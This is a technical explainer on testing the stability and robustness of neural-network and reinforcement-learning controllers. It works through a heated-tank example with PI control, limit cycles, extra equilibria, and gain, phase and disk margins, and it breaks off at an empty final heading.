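# Testing the stability and robustness of neural-network and reinforcement-learning controllers

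## Feedback loops, learned policies and what stability means

A feedback controller compares a measurement with the value an operator wants and adjusts the plant to reduce the difference. Such controllers hold temperatures and pressures in refineries, keep aircraft level and position the plasma in fusion experiments. Most of them follow a short formula with two or three settings. A neural-network controller instead follows a learned function with dozens to millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from data or simulated experience. Engineers use these networks for plants that are nonlinear or strongly coupled, or where the better conventional controllers compute too slowly. But they lose the standard calculations that show, for a simple controller, whether the plant will settle and how far it can change before it stops settling. Testing a learned controller for stability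 and robustness means answering these two questions by other methods.

### One heated tank

An electric heater warms liquid flowing steadily through a stirred tank. The tank, heater and thermometer make up the plant. The thermometer reading is the measurement, and the heater output, in percent of full power, is the action. The setpoint is 60 °C, the temperature the operator wants. A 6 °C drop in the temperature of the incoming liquid is a disturbance.

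Three numbers describe how the tank responds. Its heater gain is 2 °C per percent, meaning that one extra percent of power, left on, eventually warms the liquid by 2 °C. Its dead time is 2 minutes, during which the thermometer shows no change, for instance because the liquid has to travel down a pipe to reach it. Its time constant is 10 minutes, the time the reading then takes to complete 63 percent of its total change. So 12 minutes after a one-percent increase in power, the reading is up by about 1.3 °C, and after 32 minutes by 1.9 °C. Åström and Murray (2020) explain in *Feedback Systems* that an engineer can get all three numbers from a single "bump test", which involves letting the plant settle, changing the heater power, and recording the temperature until it settles again.

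An operator who fixes the heater power and walks away is running the tank in open loop. Connecting the thermometer to the heater through a controller closes the loop, so the heater and the temperature then affect each other. This feedback can cause growing temperature swings, which the tank alone never could. Suppose the controller adds power in proportion to the error, but works from a reading that is two minutes old. If it reacts strongly, it keeps doing so after the liquid has reached 60 °C, and the tank overshoots. The correction for the overshoot is also late. If the controller adds more than about 4.25 percent of power per degree of error, the swings in this tank repeat roughly every seven and a half minutes and grow until the heater reaches its limits.

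### PI control and the transfer function

A proportional-integral (PI) controller computes the change in heater output, u, from the error e, which is the setpoint minus the measurement:

u = kp·e + ki·∫e dt

The first term reacts to the present error. With kp at 0.95 percent per degree, a tank that is 1 °C too cold gets 0.95 percent more power at once. The second term accumulates past error. With ki at 0.14 percent per degree per minute, the same 1 °C adds a further 0.14 percent for every minute it lasts. (Both values come from a tuning rule in Åström and Murray's book for plants with a gain, a time constant and a dead time.) The second term matters when the feed turns 6 °C colder and the heater has to supply 3 percent more power indefinitely. A proportional term alone produces extra power only while an error exists, so the tank would settle about 2 °C too cold. The integral keeps growing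 until the error is gone. Åström and Murray prove, for nonlinear plants too, that if every signal in the loop settles to a constant, the error must be zero, since otherwise the integral would still be changing. The proof assumes that the loop settles. In *Integral action*, Boyd works through the example of a heated plate and finds that too small an integral gain removes the error slowly, while too large a gain causes oscillation or instability. A neural policy has to compete with PI controllers and their close relatives. A 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper found that 97 percent of the regulatory ones used the PID form, which adds a term for the error's rate of change.

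A transfer function is a formula for how a linear system responds to a sine wave at every frequency. For the tank, with time in minutes, it is

P(s) = 2·e^(−2s) / (1 + 10s)

Substituting s = iω into the plant's transfer function, where ω is the frequency in radians per minute, gives the size and lag of the response. If the heater swings by 1 percent once an hour, the temperature swings by 1.4 °C and lags by about 10 minutes. If the heater swings once every ten minutes, the temperature swings by only 0.3 °C but lags by more than four minutes, which is nearly half a cycle. At a lag of half a cycle, a correction arrives with the wrong sign and adds to the swing instead of damping it. Multiplying the plant's transfer function by the controller's therefore shows, before the system is run, whether the closed loop is stable and with what gain and phase margins. A neural network as a whole has no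 transfer function, because doubling its input need not double its output.

### How engineers obtain a neural policy

Machine learning researchers call a controller a policy, and they speak of maximizing reward where control engineers speak of minimizing cost. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) treats the two vocabularies as descriptions of one problem. A policy for the tank might take in the last few temperatures and heater outputs and return a new heater output each minute. It needs the past values because of the dead time, which means that the current reading does not reflect heat still on its way to the thermometer.

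In reinforcement learning, the network starts with more or less arbitrary actions on a simulated tank. Each step receives a penalty, such as the squared temperature error plus a small term for moving the heater. The training algorithm runs many episodes with different starting temperatures and disturbances, and after each batch it adjusts the network's parameters to favor actions that led to a lower total penalty. This procedure does not explicitly require stability. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard formulations do not inherently address closed-loop stability or the removal of steady error.

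Vernade and colleagues work through one well-understood case in which low cost and stability coincide. The plant is linear, the cost is quadratic in the deviation and the action, and J is the total future cost from the current state under the best possible policy. After each step, J has fallen by exactly the cost of that step. If every deviation has a cost, J keeps falling and the state converges to the target. However, training algorithms commonly discount the future, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below one. The change in J over a step is then (1 − γ) times J at the next state, minus the cost of the step. This change can be positive, so the argument fails. A trained network is also only approximately optimal, even in the simulator.

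The other route is imitation, usually of model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of actions, applies the first one, and plans again at the next sample. This planning can be too slow for the plant. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a substitute, which is to solve the planning problem offline for many states and fit a network to the resulting pairs of states and best actions. The network is quick to evaluate, but it generally loses the original controller's stability guarantee because small copying errors feed back through the plant and can grow.

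Their remedy is to treat the copying error as a disturbance at the plant's input and to bound it. Let L₁ and L₂ be the steepest slopes of the original controller and of the network, let ε₀ be the largest error at any training point, and let δ be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest training point. The copying error is then at most (L₁ + L₂)·δ + ε₀. If the original controller tolerates input disturbances of that size, the copy is stable too. Meeting this condition can require a lot of training data. Suppose the two slopes on the tank are 1 and 1.5 percent per degree, the training error is 0.1 percent and the original tolerates 0.6 percent. Then δ can be at most 0.2 °C, so covering a range of 40 °C takes 100 evenly spaced points. With four state variables instead of one, the same spacing takes 100 million points. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*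 (2025) changes the training objective instead. The new objective scores the network's action by an estimate of the predictive controller's cost from the next state, and the paper gives conditions under which minimizing that score yields a stable loop.

### Three meanings of stability

The state of a closed loop is everything needed to predict what the loop will do next. For the tank under PI control, this includes the liquid's temperature, the heat already on its way to the thermometer and the controller's accumulated integral. An operating point is stable if, for any distance we choose, the state stays within that distance of it whenever it starts close enough. The point is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it from nearby. In a linear loop without actuator limits, convergence from nearby implies convergence from everywhere. A nonlinear loop may converge only from some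 starting states, which form the operating point's region of attraction.

Real plants rarely converge to a point. If the tank's heater moves only in whole percents, the steady temperatures it can hold lie 2 °C apart, and a setpoint between two of them leaves a PI loop oscillating. Practical stability requires only that the state enter a small band around the operating point within a finite time and remain there. In a comparison of methods, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) attributes asymptotic stability to predictive control but only "ultimate upper-boundedness", a property of this weaker kind, to reinforcement learning. A claim of practical stability must include the width of the band, because a policy that holds the tank within half a degree and one that lets it wander over fifteen degrees are both practically stable for some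 band.

A third definition concerns disturbances that never stop, such as a feed temperature that drifts all day. The 2006 draft of Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* describes stability as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. In a linear loop, asymptotic stability guarantees this, and doubling the disturbance doubles the response. With a learned policy, asymptotic stability does not automatically guarantee bounded errors, and the response may not scale with the disturbance. Keeping errors bounded is also very easy on many process plants. The heated tank is stable without a controller and its heater power is limited, so its temperature stays bounded under any policy, even one that switches the heater between zero and full power at random. It is therefore more useful to measure how large an error a disturbance of a given size causes.

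### Stability, performance and robustness

Performance is how well a stable loop does its job: how fast it recovers, how much error it leaves, what it costs to run. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a loop that had stability without performance. The plant was the heating network of a research factory, with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. Every three minutes a policy trained in a simulator chose among three settings for each of four devices, and a rule-based fallback controller took over whenever the buffer tank left its permitted temperature range. The authors judged operation stable both in simulation and on the plant. The supply temperature told a different story:

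| Shortfall below target temperature | Simulation, 90 days | Plant, 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | 1.1 K | 1.1 K |
| Learned policy | 0.9 K | 3.5 K |

The trial lasted only three days, and the two plant runs began from different storage temperatures. But the rule-based controller scored the same in both settings, so it is unlikely that the plant trial was simply harder. Part of the stability came from the policy's crude approach of keeping the storage permanently switched on, which made the whole network slower to heat and cool. The policy gained nothing from changes in electricity prices.

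A controller is robust if it keeps working when the plant changes or differs from what the designer assumed. (Some authors, including Vernade and colleagues, also use the word for staying near the target under random disturbances.) A loop can perform well without being robust. The oldest tuning rules for PI controllers, which Ziegler and Nichols published in 1942, give the heated tank a kp of 2.25 and a ki of 0.34. When cold feed arrives, the error summed over time is less than half what it is with the gentler settings above. But if a technician fits a stronger heating element, so that one percent of power adds 3.4 °C instead of 2 °C, the Ziegler–Nichols loop oscillates more and more widely, because it is stable only up to about 3.3 °C per percent. The gentler loop stays stable up to nearly 8 °C per percent. A trial on the original tank that measured only speed of recovery would have favoured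 the Ziegler–Nichols settings.

### Trials, simulation and proof

Evidence on these properties comes from trials on the plant, simulation and mathematical proof. A trial tests the controller against real dead times, sticking valves and noisy sensors, but it is slow, puts equipment at risk and covers only the conditions that occur during the trial. When Lawrence and colleagues surveyed the field, they found few reinforcement-learning controllers on physical process equipment. Most of these tuned PID loops or handled a few variables, and laboratory tanks were the most common plant.

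Simulation makes it practical to test thousands of starting states and disturbances, including dangerous ones, but the results depend on how accurate the model is. In the factory case, Lademann and colleagues report that the calibrated simulator matched measured electricity totals to within 6 percent and gas totals to within 5 percent over two days. It did not match the supply temperature as well under the learned policy. Timing errors average out in energy totals, but a temperature controller is sensitive to them. Several calibrated parameters had already ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign that the calibration was compensating for something missing from the model.

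A proof covers infinitely many starting states, which no number of runs can do, but it applies only to the equations that model the plant. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) applies one such method to a small network, with two hidden layers of five neurons each, trained on 62,500 samples to imitate a predictive controller. The plant was a linear model with a limited input. No controller could have stabilized it from every starting state, and the analysis estimated a region of attraction for the closed loop. Such a result does not cover a real plant whose gain or dead time differs from the model's, unless the proof allowed for that difference.

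## Why a few step tests suffice for a linear controller but not for a learned one

An engineer can check a tuned PI controller for the heated tank in an afternoon with two step tests. The first raises the setpoint from 60 to 61 °C, the second makes the feed slightly colder, and in each the engineer records the temperature until it settles. If the loop is linear, these two records predict its response to every other setpoint change and feed disturbance. The same tests on a neural policy predict much less about how it will respond to other changes.

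### What a step response establishes in a linear loop

The prediction assumes superposition, scaling and time invariance. Superposition means that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone. Scaling means that doubling the input doubles the response, and reversing the input reverses it. Time invariance means that the same step gives the same response whenever it is applied. Superposition also means that the response to a step doesn't depend on the operating point. For example, a 1 °C step at 75 °C is equivalent to a 15 °C step from 60 °C whose response has already settled, plus a new 1 °C step, so the new step produces the same response as it did at 60 °C.

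Any setpoint history can then be cut into a staircase of small steps. If s(t) is the response to a one-degree step, and the staircase has steps of size Δₖ at times tₖ, the temperature moves by

y(t) = Σ Δₖ·s(t − tₖ)

Toronto Metropolitan University's course text *Standard Time Inputs* uses this argument to justify testing with a few standard signals, since nobody can try the infinitely many inputs a loop may meet. The same sum works for the tank without a controller. Running the heater 1 percent higher warms the liquid by 1.26 °C after 12 minutes and 1.90 °C after 32 minutes. If the heater runs 3 percent higher for only 20 minutes, then 32 minutes after the start the liquid is 3 × (1.90 − 1.26), or about 1.9 °C, warmer.

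The step response of a linear control loop also gives the largest deviation that any setpoint signal of limited size can cause. Suppose that after a 1 °C setpoint step the temperature rises by 1.2 °C and then falls back by 0.2 °C, moving 1.4 °C in total. Then no setpoint signal that stays within 1 °C of 60 °C can push the temperature more than 1.4 °C away from 60 °C, however its changes are timed.

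Step tests can miss some problems even when the controller is linear. If ki is one tenth of kp, the PI controller exactly cancels the tank's ten-minute time constant in the setpoint response, and the time constant shows up only in the response to a feed disturbance. In an unstable plant, a growing mode could be missing from the setpoint response in the same way, which is one reason to run the feed disturbance test too. Sensor noise can mask a small oscillation, and a short record can end before a slowly growing one becomes visible. Small steps also don't test saturation, which is nonlinear, because a 1 °C step initially takes only about 1 percent more power and leaves the heater far from its limits.

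### One network at two setpoints

Now suppose a neural policy sets the heater power from the current temperature and the setpoint. Near 60 °C its local slope, which acts as kp, is 1.5 percent per degree. The tank's heater gain is 2, so the loop gain is 3. This is well below the tank's limit of about 8.5, which corresponds to a slope of about 4.25 percent per degree, and a small disturbance dies out within one swing.

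At a setpoint of 75 °C the same network has a slope of 6 percent per degree, which gives a loop gain of 12. Any small upset then starts an oscillation that repeats about every seven minutes, with each swing roughly 2.4 times as large as the last. The tank is the same at both setpoints, and a PI controller would have applied the same kp, so the test at 60 °C would have covered 75 °C as well. Training can easily produce a network whose slope varies this much, because the usual training penalty contains no term for the slope.

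A step test at 75 °C would reveal this fault at once. The engineer could test at every setpoint in use, but that would require many more tests. Some faults don't show up even in a test at the right setpoint.

### Size, direction and memory

Many policies use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. A network of ReLUs divides the space of measurements into regions and applies one linear law in each, with abrupt changes of slope at the boundaries. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted the boundaries that simulated walking and swimming robots crossed while controlled by networks of 32 to 192 neurons. The density of regions grew mainly with the number of neurons. For a representative task, the number of crossings along a fixed path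 rose by about half during training. They compare the regions to gain scheduling, in which an engineer assigns a different linear controller to each operating range. That engineer, however, knows where the ranges meet and can test each one.

A policy with only two or three ReLUs can pass a small step test on the tank and still be unstable for larger swings. Suppose its slope is 1.5 percent per degree within 1 °C of the setpoint and 6 percent per degree beyond that. A 1 °C step then settles well. For larger swings, a standard approximation treats the oscillation as a sine wave and averages the policy's gain over it. This average reaches the critical gain of 4.25 percent per degree at a swing of about 3.2 °C either side of the setpoint. Smaller swings die out, while larger ones grow until the heater reaches its limits. Scaling therefore fails, and so does superposition. Two disturbances that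 would each cause a 2 °C swing that dies out can together cause a 4 °C swing, which grows.

Reversing an input can also change more than the sign of a learned controller's response. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, balanced a real pendulum on a cart using a ReLU policy with 46 hidden neurons, then tapped the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. It recovered quickly from counterclockwise taps and slowly from clockwise ones. The equations for the pendulum and cart are symmetric, so a linear controller would have produced mirror-image recoveries. Xu and Tran attribute the difference to the network, whose design did not enforce the symmetry. Tapping the pendulum in only one direction would have given a wrong idea of how fast it recovers.

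A network with frozen weights is still time-invariant in the strict sense, because it responds identically whenever everything in the loop starts from the same state. But a recurrent network carries internal memory from one time step to the next. A PI controller has memory too, but the remaining effect of an earlier upset only adds a decaying term to the recorded response. In a recurrent network, that remaining effect can change the response to the new step itself, so two identical step tests an hour apart may give different results.

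### Limit cycles and extra resting points

The growing oscillation at 75 °C cannot grow forever. If the policy's output flattens once the error exceeds 1 °C, it never moves the heater by more than 6 percent either way. Its average gain then falls as the swings get larger, and the sine-wave approximation predicts that it reaches the critical value when the temperature swings about 1.7 °C either side of the setpoint. Smaller swings grow to that size and larger ones shrink to it, so the loop has a limit cycle, an oscillation of fixed size to which it returns after a disturbance. A linear loop cannot have a limit cycle, because if it can sustain an oscillation at one size, it can sustain the same oscillation at any size.

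Trained policies can keep moving where they should settle. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started pairs of simulated runs one ten-thousandth of a unit apart and measured whether they converged. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, policies from two common training algorithms, SAC and TD3, settled. Policies from a third, Dreamer V3, kept orbiting a region of high reward, and neighboring runs drifted apart, so the motion was chaotic rather than strictly periodic. All three algorithms scored well, so no one could have told from the reward alone which policies settled.

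The evidence from hardware is less clear. Xu and Tran trained a second policy on a simplified model, and it balanced the pendulum in simulation. In three of five laboratory runs, it lost the pendulum or ran the cart off the track. In the other two, it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds while the cart shook back and forth continuously. Those runs are too short to distinguish a true limit cycle from noise that the policy keeps amplifying. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that the internal memory of recurrent policies settles into closed loops and returns to them after a disturbance to the robot or to the memory. The experiments restarted the robot at intervals, which helps to close the loop. The paper counts this looping as a source of robustness. That is reasonable for repetitive tasks, but in a tank that should stay at 60 °C,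 an oscillation that survives every disturbance would be a fault.

A policy can also hold the plant steady in the wrong place. With feed at 20 °C, holding the liquid at temperature T takes (T − 20)/2 percent of power. The tank can rest wherever the policy happens to supply exactly that amount. Consider a network with a setpoint of 60 °C that behaves well nearby and badly above 65 °C, where it saw little training:

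| Liquid temperature | Power needed to stay there | Power from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 20% | 20% |
| 65 °C | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| 70.7 °C | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 75 °C | 27.5% | 35% |
| 80 °C | 30% | 30% |

The two columns agree at 60, 70.7 and 80 °C. The tank is stable at 60 and 80 °C, but at 70.7 °C the slightest push moves it away from balance. If a long disturbance heats the liquid well past 70.7 °C, it ends up at 80 °C even though the setpoint is still 60 °C. This happens because the policy adds power as the liquid gets hotter between 65 and 75 °C. A small step test still passes at both stable temperatures.

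Given a model, an engineer can look for such points directly. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) describes a procedure that solves numerically for states at which plant and policy together stand still, then checks from the local slopes whether small deviations shrink. The paper notes that the point found generally differs from the target. This search does not find oscillations. A simulation started near an unstable resting point will reveal some of them, but *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) describes hidden oscillations, which no simulation started close to a resting point can reach. The tank with slopes of 1.5 and 6 has a hidden oscillation, since only a large upset starts it.

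### Checking every slope

Checking that a network's slope never exceeds the linear limit does not guarantee that the policy is stable. In 1957 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman conjectured that this check would be enough for a linear plant with one nonlinear element in the loop. According to *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2020), the conjecture holds for plants without dead time up to third order but fails for higher orders. *Analysis of Lur'e dominant systems in the frequency domain* (2017) gives a fourth-order counterexample whose nonlinearity, tanh(y) + 0.01y, is close to a standard artificial neuron. Its slope stays within the linear limit everywhere, but simulations from one distant starting point oscillate.

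With dead time, the failure can occur in a plant of only third order. Heath, Carrasco and Zhang (2021), in *Phase limitations of multipliers at harmonics*, closed the loop around such a plant with a gain of 2, below its critical gain of 2.09. The linear loop settles after a step. Adding a simple limit on the signal can only lower the gain, but the same step then starts what looks like a permanent oscillation.

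Heath and his coauthors also report that second-order plants with dead time satisfy the conjecture, and the tank is simpler than those. So a policy that depends only on the current temperature, never adds power as the liquid warms, and keeps its slope below 4.25 percent per degree everywhere should be safe on it. This assumes the policy acts continuously. If it updates once a minute, the loop runs in discrete time, where counterexamples exist from second order upward, and the two-minute dead time alone adds two state variables. A slope check is still worth doing, because a slope above the limit at an operating point proves the loop is unstable there.

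### Real PID loops are nonlinear too

No plant satisfies the three premises. Valves stick, heaters reach full power, and the plant's own gain shifts with throughput, so a few step tests do not fully validate a PID loop either. These departures can matter a great deal. Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, found a limit cycle in a model of an unstable aircraft under proportional feedback alone, once they limited the elevator's speed to 10 degrees per second.

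The PID case is easier because the controller adds little uncertainty. Its two or three gains are the same at every operating point, so the engineer only has to consider how the plant varies. For the tank with the gentle PI settings, that means judging whether the heater gain could nearly quadruple, and an engineer usually knows whether that is plausible. The proportional term also always pushes the temperature toward the setpoint. A network needs a special design to guarantee that it never responds to a higher temperature with more heat, and without that guarantee the extra resting points in the table are possible.

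This simplicity can even turn one linear test into a guarantee for nonlinear plants. Zhao, Zhu and Guo (2026), in *Necessary and Sufficient Criteria for Global PID Regulation of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, consider plants in which the input affects an acceleration, as in a positioning stage. Position and velocity errors may reinforce themselves with strengths of at most L₁ and L₂, and a unit of input always adds at least a unit of acceleration. One set of PID gains, kd being the gain on the error's rate of change, brings every such plant to every setpoint from every start exactly when

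ki > 0, kp > L₁ and (kp − L₁)(kd − L₂) > ki

These are the stability conditions for a single linear plant, the worst in the class. If L₁ and L₂ are both 1 and kp and kd are both 3, any positive ki below 4 satisfies them. The theorem leaves out dead time and actuator limits, so it does not cover the tank. With several interacting variables, the theorem needs a symmetry condition, without which no fixed gains work for the whole class. It also relies on constant controller gains, which a general neural policy does not have.

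A few step tests are still not enough when the network sits on top of conventional control loops. Robot policies often send position targets to simple joint controllers, whose gains traditionally indicated how stiffly the arm would resist a push. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained one policy that held its pose firmly through soft joint controllers and another that gave way through stiff ones, so the joint gains no longer indicated how the whole system would behave.

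The difference is still one of degree. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, point out that a digital PID controller is exactly a recurrent network with a fixed linear memory and three adjustable weights, so everything a step test establishes for the PID also holds for that network. Larger policies can also be fairly simple over the range that matters. *Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) replaces a trained policy with a low-order polynomial and derives stability limits from the polynomial. Hardware experiments over a wide range of states and physical parameters agreed with the analysis.

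## Gain, phase and disk margins of a neural policy

Near an operating point, a smooth neural network acts almost like a fixed gain, which has a transfer function. An engineer can therefore calculate the loop's gain and phase margins at that point, much as for a PI controller. The calculation requires the network's weights and a linear model of the plant. Without a trustworthy model, the engineer can instead measure the margins by amplifying or delaying the policy's actions until the loop begins to oscillate.

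Some industries already use such margins when approving controllers. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations include gain and phase margins (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024, *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*). A typical requirement is that the loop tolerates a doubling or halving of its gain and 45 degrees of extra phase lag.

### Calculating the margins of the heated tank

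The calculation starts from an equilibrium, where neither the plant's state nor the policy's output is changing. The equilibrium may differ from the setpoint, so the slopes are taken at the equilibrium. Suppose the tank's policy holds it at exactly 60 °C with 20 percent power.

The next step is to compute the Jacobian, the table of slopes of each network output with respect to each input. Automatic differentiation does this exactly by applying the chain rule layer by layer. All common training software includes it because training uses the same operation. The simplest tank policy has one input and one output, so its Jacobian is a single number, which the engineer must still convert into physical units. If the network receives the temperature divided by 100 and returns a value between −1 and 1 for a heater range of 0 to 100 percent, a slope of 3 inside the network is 1.5 percent of power per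 degree at the heater. An engineer who forgets the scaling and uses 3 instead of 1.5 doubles the calculated loop gain, which makes every margin come out too small.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, applied these steps to networks that steer a simulated quadcopter to a hover. The linearized loop is the sum of two matrices, one for the vehicle's own dynamics and one for the feedback through the network's Jacobian. Small deviations die out if every eigenvalue of the sum has a negative real part. They also had to make sure the vehicle would come to rest at the target. The optimal trajectories in their training data all ended there, but with different actions. A network trained on such contradictory examples usually learns roughly their average, so they replaced the recorded actions at the target with the thrust that holds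 a hover.

Eigenvalues show whether the loop is stable, but not by how much. For that, the engineer cuts the loop at the actuator, on paper. A small sine wave goes into the heater, passes through the tank and the policy, and comes back as the heater command the policy would have sent. The ratio of the returning wave to the original, with its sign reversed because the feedback is negative, is the loop's transfer function, L. With a slope of 1.5 percent per degree it is

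L(s) = 3·e^(−2s) / (1 + 10s)

The returning wave is as large as the original when √(1 + 100ω²) = 3, which gives a frequency ω of about 0.28 radians per minute, or one cycle every 22 minutes. At this crossover frequency, the wave lags by 103 degrees, 71 from the tank's time constant and 32 from its dead time. An oscillation sustains itself at a lag of 180 degrees, so the phase margin is about 77 degrees, or 1.35 radians. Dividing this by the crossover frequency gives a delay margin of about 4.8 minutes.

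The gain margin is measured at a higher frequency, 0.84 radians per minute, where the lag reaches 180 degrees. The loop gain there is 3/8.5, or 0.35, so it could grow by a factor of about 2.8 before the loop became unstable. The gentle PI settings for the same tank have a gain margin of 3.9 and a phase margin of 56 degrees. By these measures, the network is about as robust as an ordinary PI controller at this operating point. At 75 °C, where the slope of the example network rises to 6, the same calculation gives a gain margin of 0.71. A value below one means that the loop is already unstable, and here the gain would have to fall by 29 percent to stabilize it.

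None of this requires special software once the engineer has the Jacobian. MathWorks' *Stability Analysis*, a page in the 2026 documentation of a widely used control package, lists one command that returns the gain, phase and delay margins of a linear loop together. Izzo and colleagues find the delay margin by another route, which works for any number of states and actuators. They insert a delay τ into the feedback part of the linearized equations and increase it until a solution λ of

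det(A_s + A_N·e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0

first reaches the imaginary axis. Here A_s is the matrix for the vehicle and A_N the matrix for the feedback. On the tank this search would stop at the same 4.8 minutes.

### Policies with memory and policies with kinks

A policy that reads past measurements as well as the current one has a slope for each, and together the slopes form a small digital filter. Suppose the tank's policy updates once a minute and has slopes of −4.5 percent per degree for the current temperature and +3 for the previous one. If the liquid becomes 1 °C too warm and stays there, the policy removes 1.5 percent of power, as before. If the temperature instead alternates from one minute to the next, the response is five times as strong. The gain margin of this loop is about 1.25, whereas a policy with a slope of 1.5 on the current temperature alone has a margin of about 2.3 at the same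 update rate. Testing only the steady response would miss most of this difference.

A recurrent network needs four Jacobians, because both its action and its next internal state depend on the measurement and on the current internal state. If A, B, C and D are the slopes from state to state, measurement to state, state to action and measurement to action, the linearized policy is

K(z) = C(zI − A)⁻¹B + D

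where z stands for a shift of one time step. The internal state must also be at rest. An engineer who linearizes at the right temperature but with the memory reset to zero obtains slopes the running policy never uses.

A more basic obstacle is that a ReLU network whose operating point lies exactly on a boundary between two regions has no single slope there. Automatic differentiation returns a number anyway, usually the slope on one side. The engineer has to calculate margins for both sides, and even good margins on both do not guarantee stability, because a loop that switches repeatedly between two stable linear laws can be unstable. Izzo and colleagues avoided this problem by building their networks from softplus units, which are smooth approximations of the ReLU. Earlier work on the same quadcopter had found that the two kinds of unit trained about equally well. The smooth networks also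 have linear margins at the target, unlike the optimal controller they imitated, whose action jumps there and therefore has no slope.

Training is partly random, so the same network design can also have different margins each time it is trained. A margin applies only to the weights it was calculated for, so it needs to be recalculated after retraining.

### When gain and phase change together

The gain and phase margins each measure how much one of the two quantities can change while the other stays as modelled. In real plants, both change at once. The tank loop has a gain margin of 2.8 and a delay margin of 4.8 minutes, but it reaches the edge of stability if the heater becomes 2.2 times as strong and the dead time grows from 2 minutes to 2.63. That increase in dead time is only about an eighth of the delay margin.

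The disk margin measures tolerance to such combined changes. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, multiply the loop transfer function by a complex number f, whose size is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. In the version that treats gain increases and decreases alike, which they call zero skew, f ranges over

f = (2 + δ) / (2 − δ), for every complex δ with |δ| < α

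These values fill a disk containing 1, the case of no change. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every f in the disk. The loop reaches the edge of stability when f·L equals −1 at some frequency, and from this condition it follows that

α = the smallest value of 2·|1 + L| / |1 − L| over all frequencies

For the tank, α is 0.86. The loop tolerates gain factors from (2 − α)/(2 + α) to (2 + α)/(2 − α), or a phase change of up to 2·arctan(α/2), when only one of the two changes.

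| Disk margin α | Gain change alone | Phase change alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 to 1.29 | 14° |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.67 | 28° |
| 0.86 (the tank) | 0.40 to 2.5 | 46° |
| 1 | 0.33 to 3 | 53° |

The gain and phase margins converted from the disk margin are lower limits. The tank tolerates a gain factor of 2.8 or a phase shift of 77 degrees when only one of the two changes. The disk margin gives smaller ranges because it also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

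Seiler and colleagues construct an extreme example in which separate gain and phase margins are badly misleading. The loop has a phase margin of 45 degrees and tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1, but a small simultaneous change in gain and phase destabilizes it. They argue that engineers rarely produced such loops when designing controllers graphically, because those controllers had too few adjustable parameters. An automated search over a rich class of controllers can produce such a loop, improving both classical margins while making the loop more fragile. Their warning concerns linear design software, but neural networks are a far richer class of controllers. A disk margin takes no more computation than the other two margins, so there is little reason to omit it.

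The frequency at which the disk margin is smallest is also useful to know, because a plant model can be more accurate at some frequencies than at others. For the tank this frequency is 0.65 radians per minute, which corresponds to a period of just under ten minutes. A slow bump test determines the heater gain well but reveals less about the plant's response at that frequency. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that agree closely with a simple model at low frequencies but scatter in both gain and phase at higher ones. For such a plant, a phase margin of 45 degrees is ample in a slow loop but may be too small in a fast one.

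### Several actuators

With one heater and one thermometer, the engineer gets the same margins whether the loop is cut at the actuator or at the sensor. With more signals, the margins can depend on where the cut is made. Cutting the loop at one actuator or sensor shows how much error the loop can tolerate there while everything else behaves as modelled. Even a full set of these margins can greatly overstate the loop's robustness, because none of them accounts for errors in several signals at once.

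Seiler and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified spinning satellite that has two actuators. Either actuator's gain can take any positive value, however large or small, as long as the other is exactly right, and the phase margin at each is 90 degrees. But if one actuator delivers 10 percent less than expected and the other 10 percent more, the loop is unstable. The reason shows up in the closed loop's characteristic polynomial. With relative gain errors ε₁ and ε₂, its constant term is

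1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + 101·ε₁·ε₂

and this term has to be positive for stability. When only one error is present, the last part vanishes. With errors of −0.1 and +0.1 the first two errors cancel, the product contributes −1.01, and the total is −0.01.

A multi-loop disk margin allows independent changes in all the chosen signals at once. For the satellite's two actuators it is about 0.1, equivalent to gain factors between 0.905 and 1.105. Allowing changes in the two sensor signals as well reduces it to 0.05. The choice of signals can also matter for less contrived plants. In a model of an aircraft's pitch control, Seiler and colleagues found a disk margin of 0.77 at the control surface alone, and 0.43 when they also allowed errors in the modelled vertical force and pitching moment.

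For a neural policy, this calculation uses the full Jacobian, including the slopes that link each measurement to every actuator. Engineers often choose a network for a strongly coupled plant because of these cross-links, which checking one loop at a time handles badly.

### Measuring a margin on the plant or simulator

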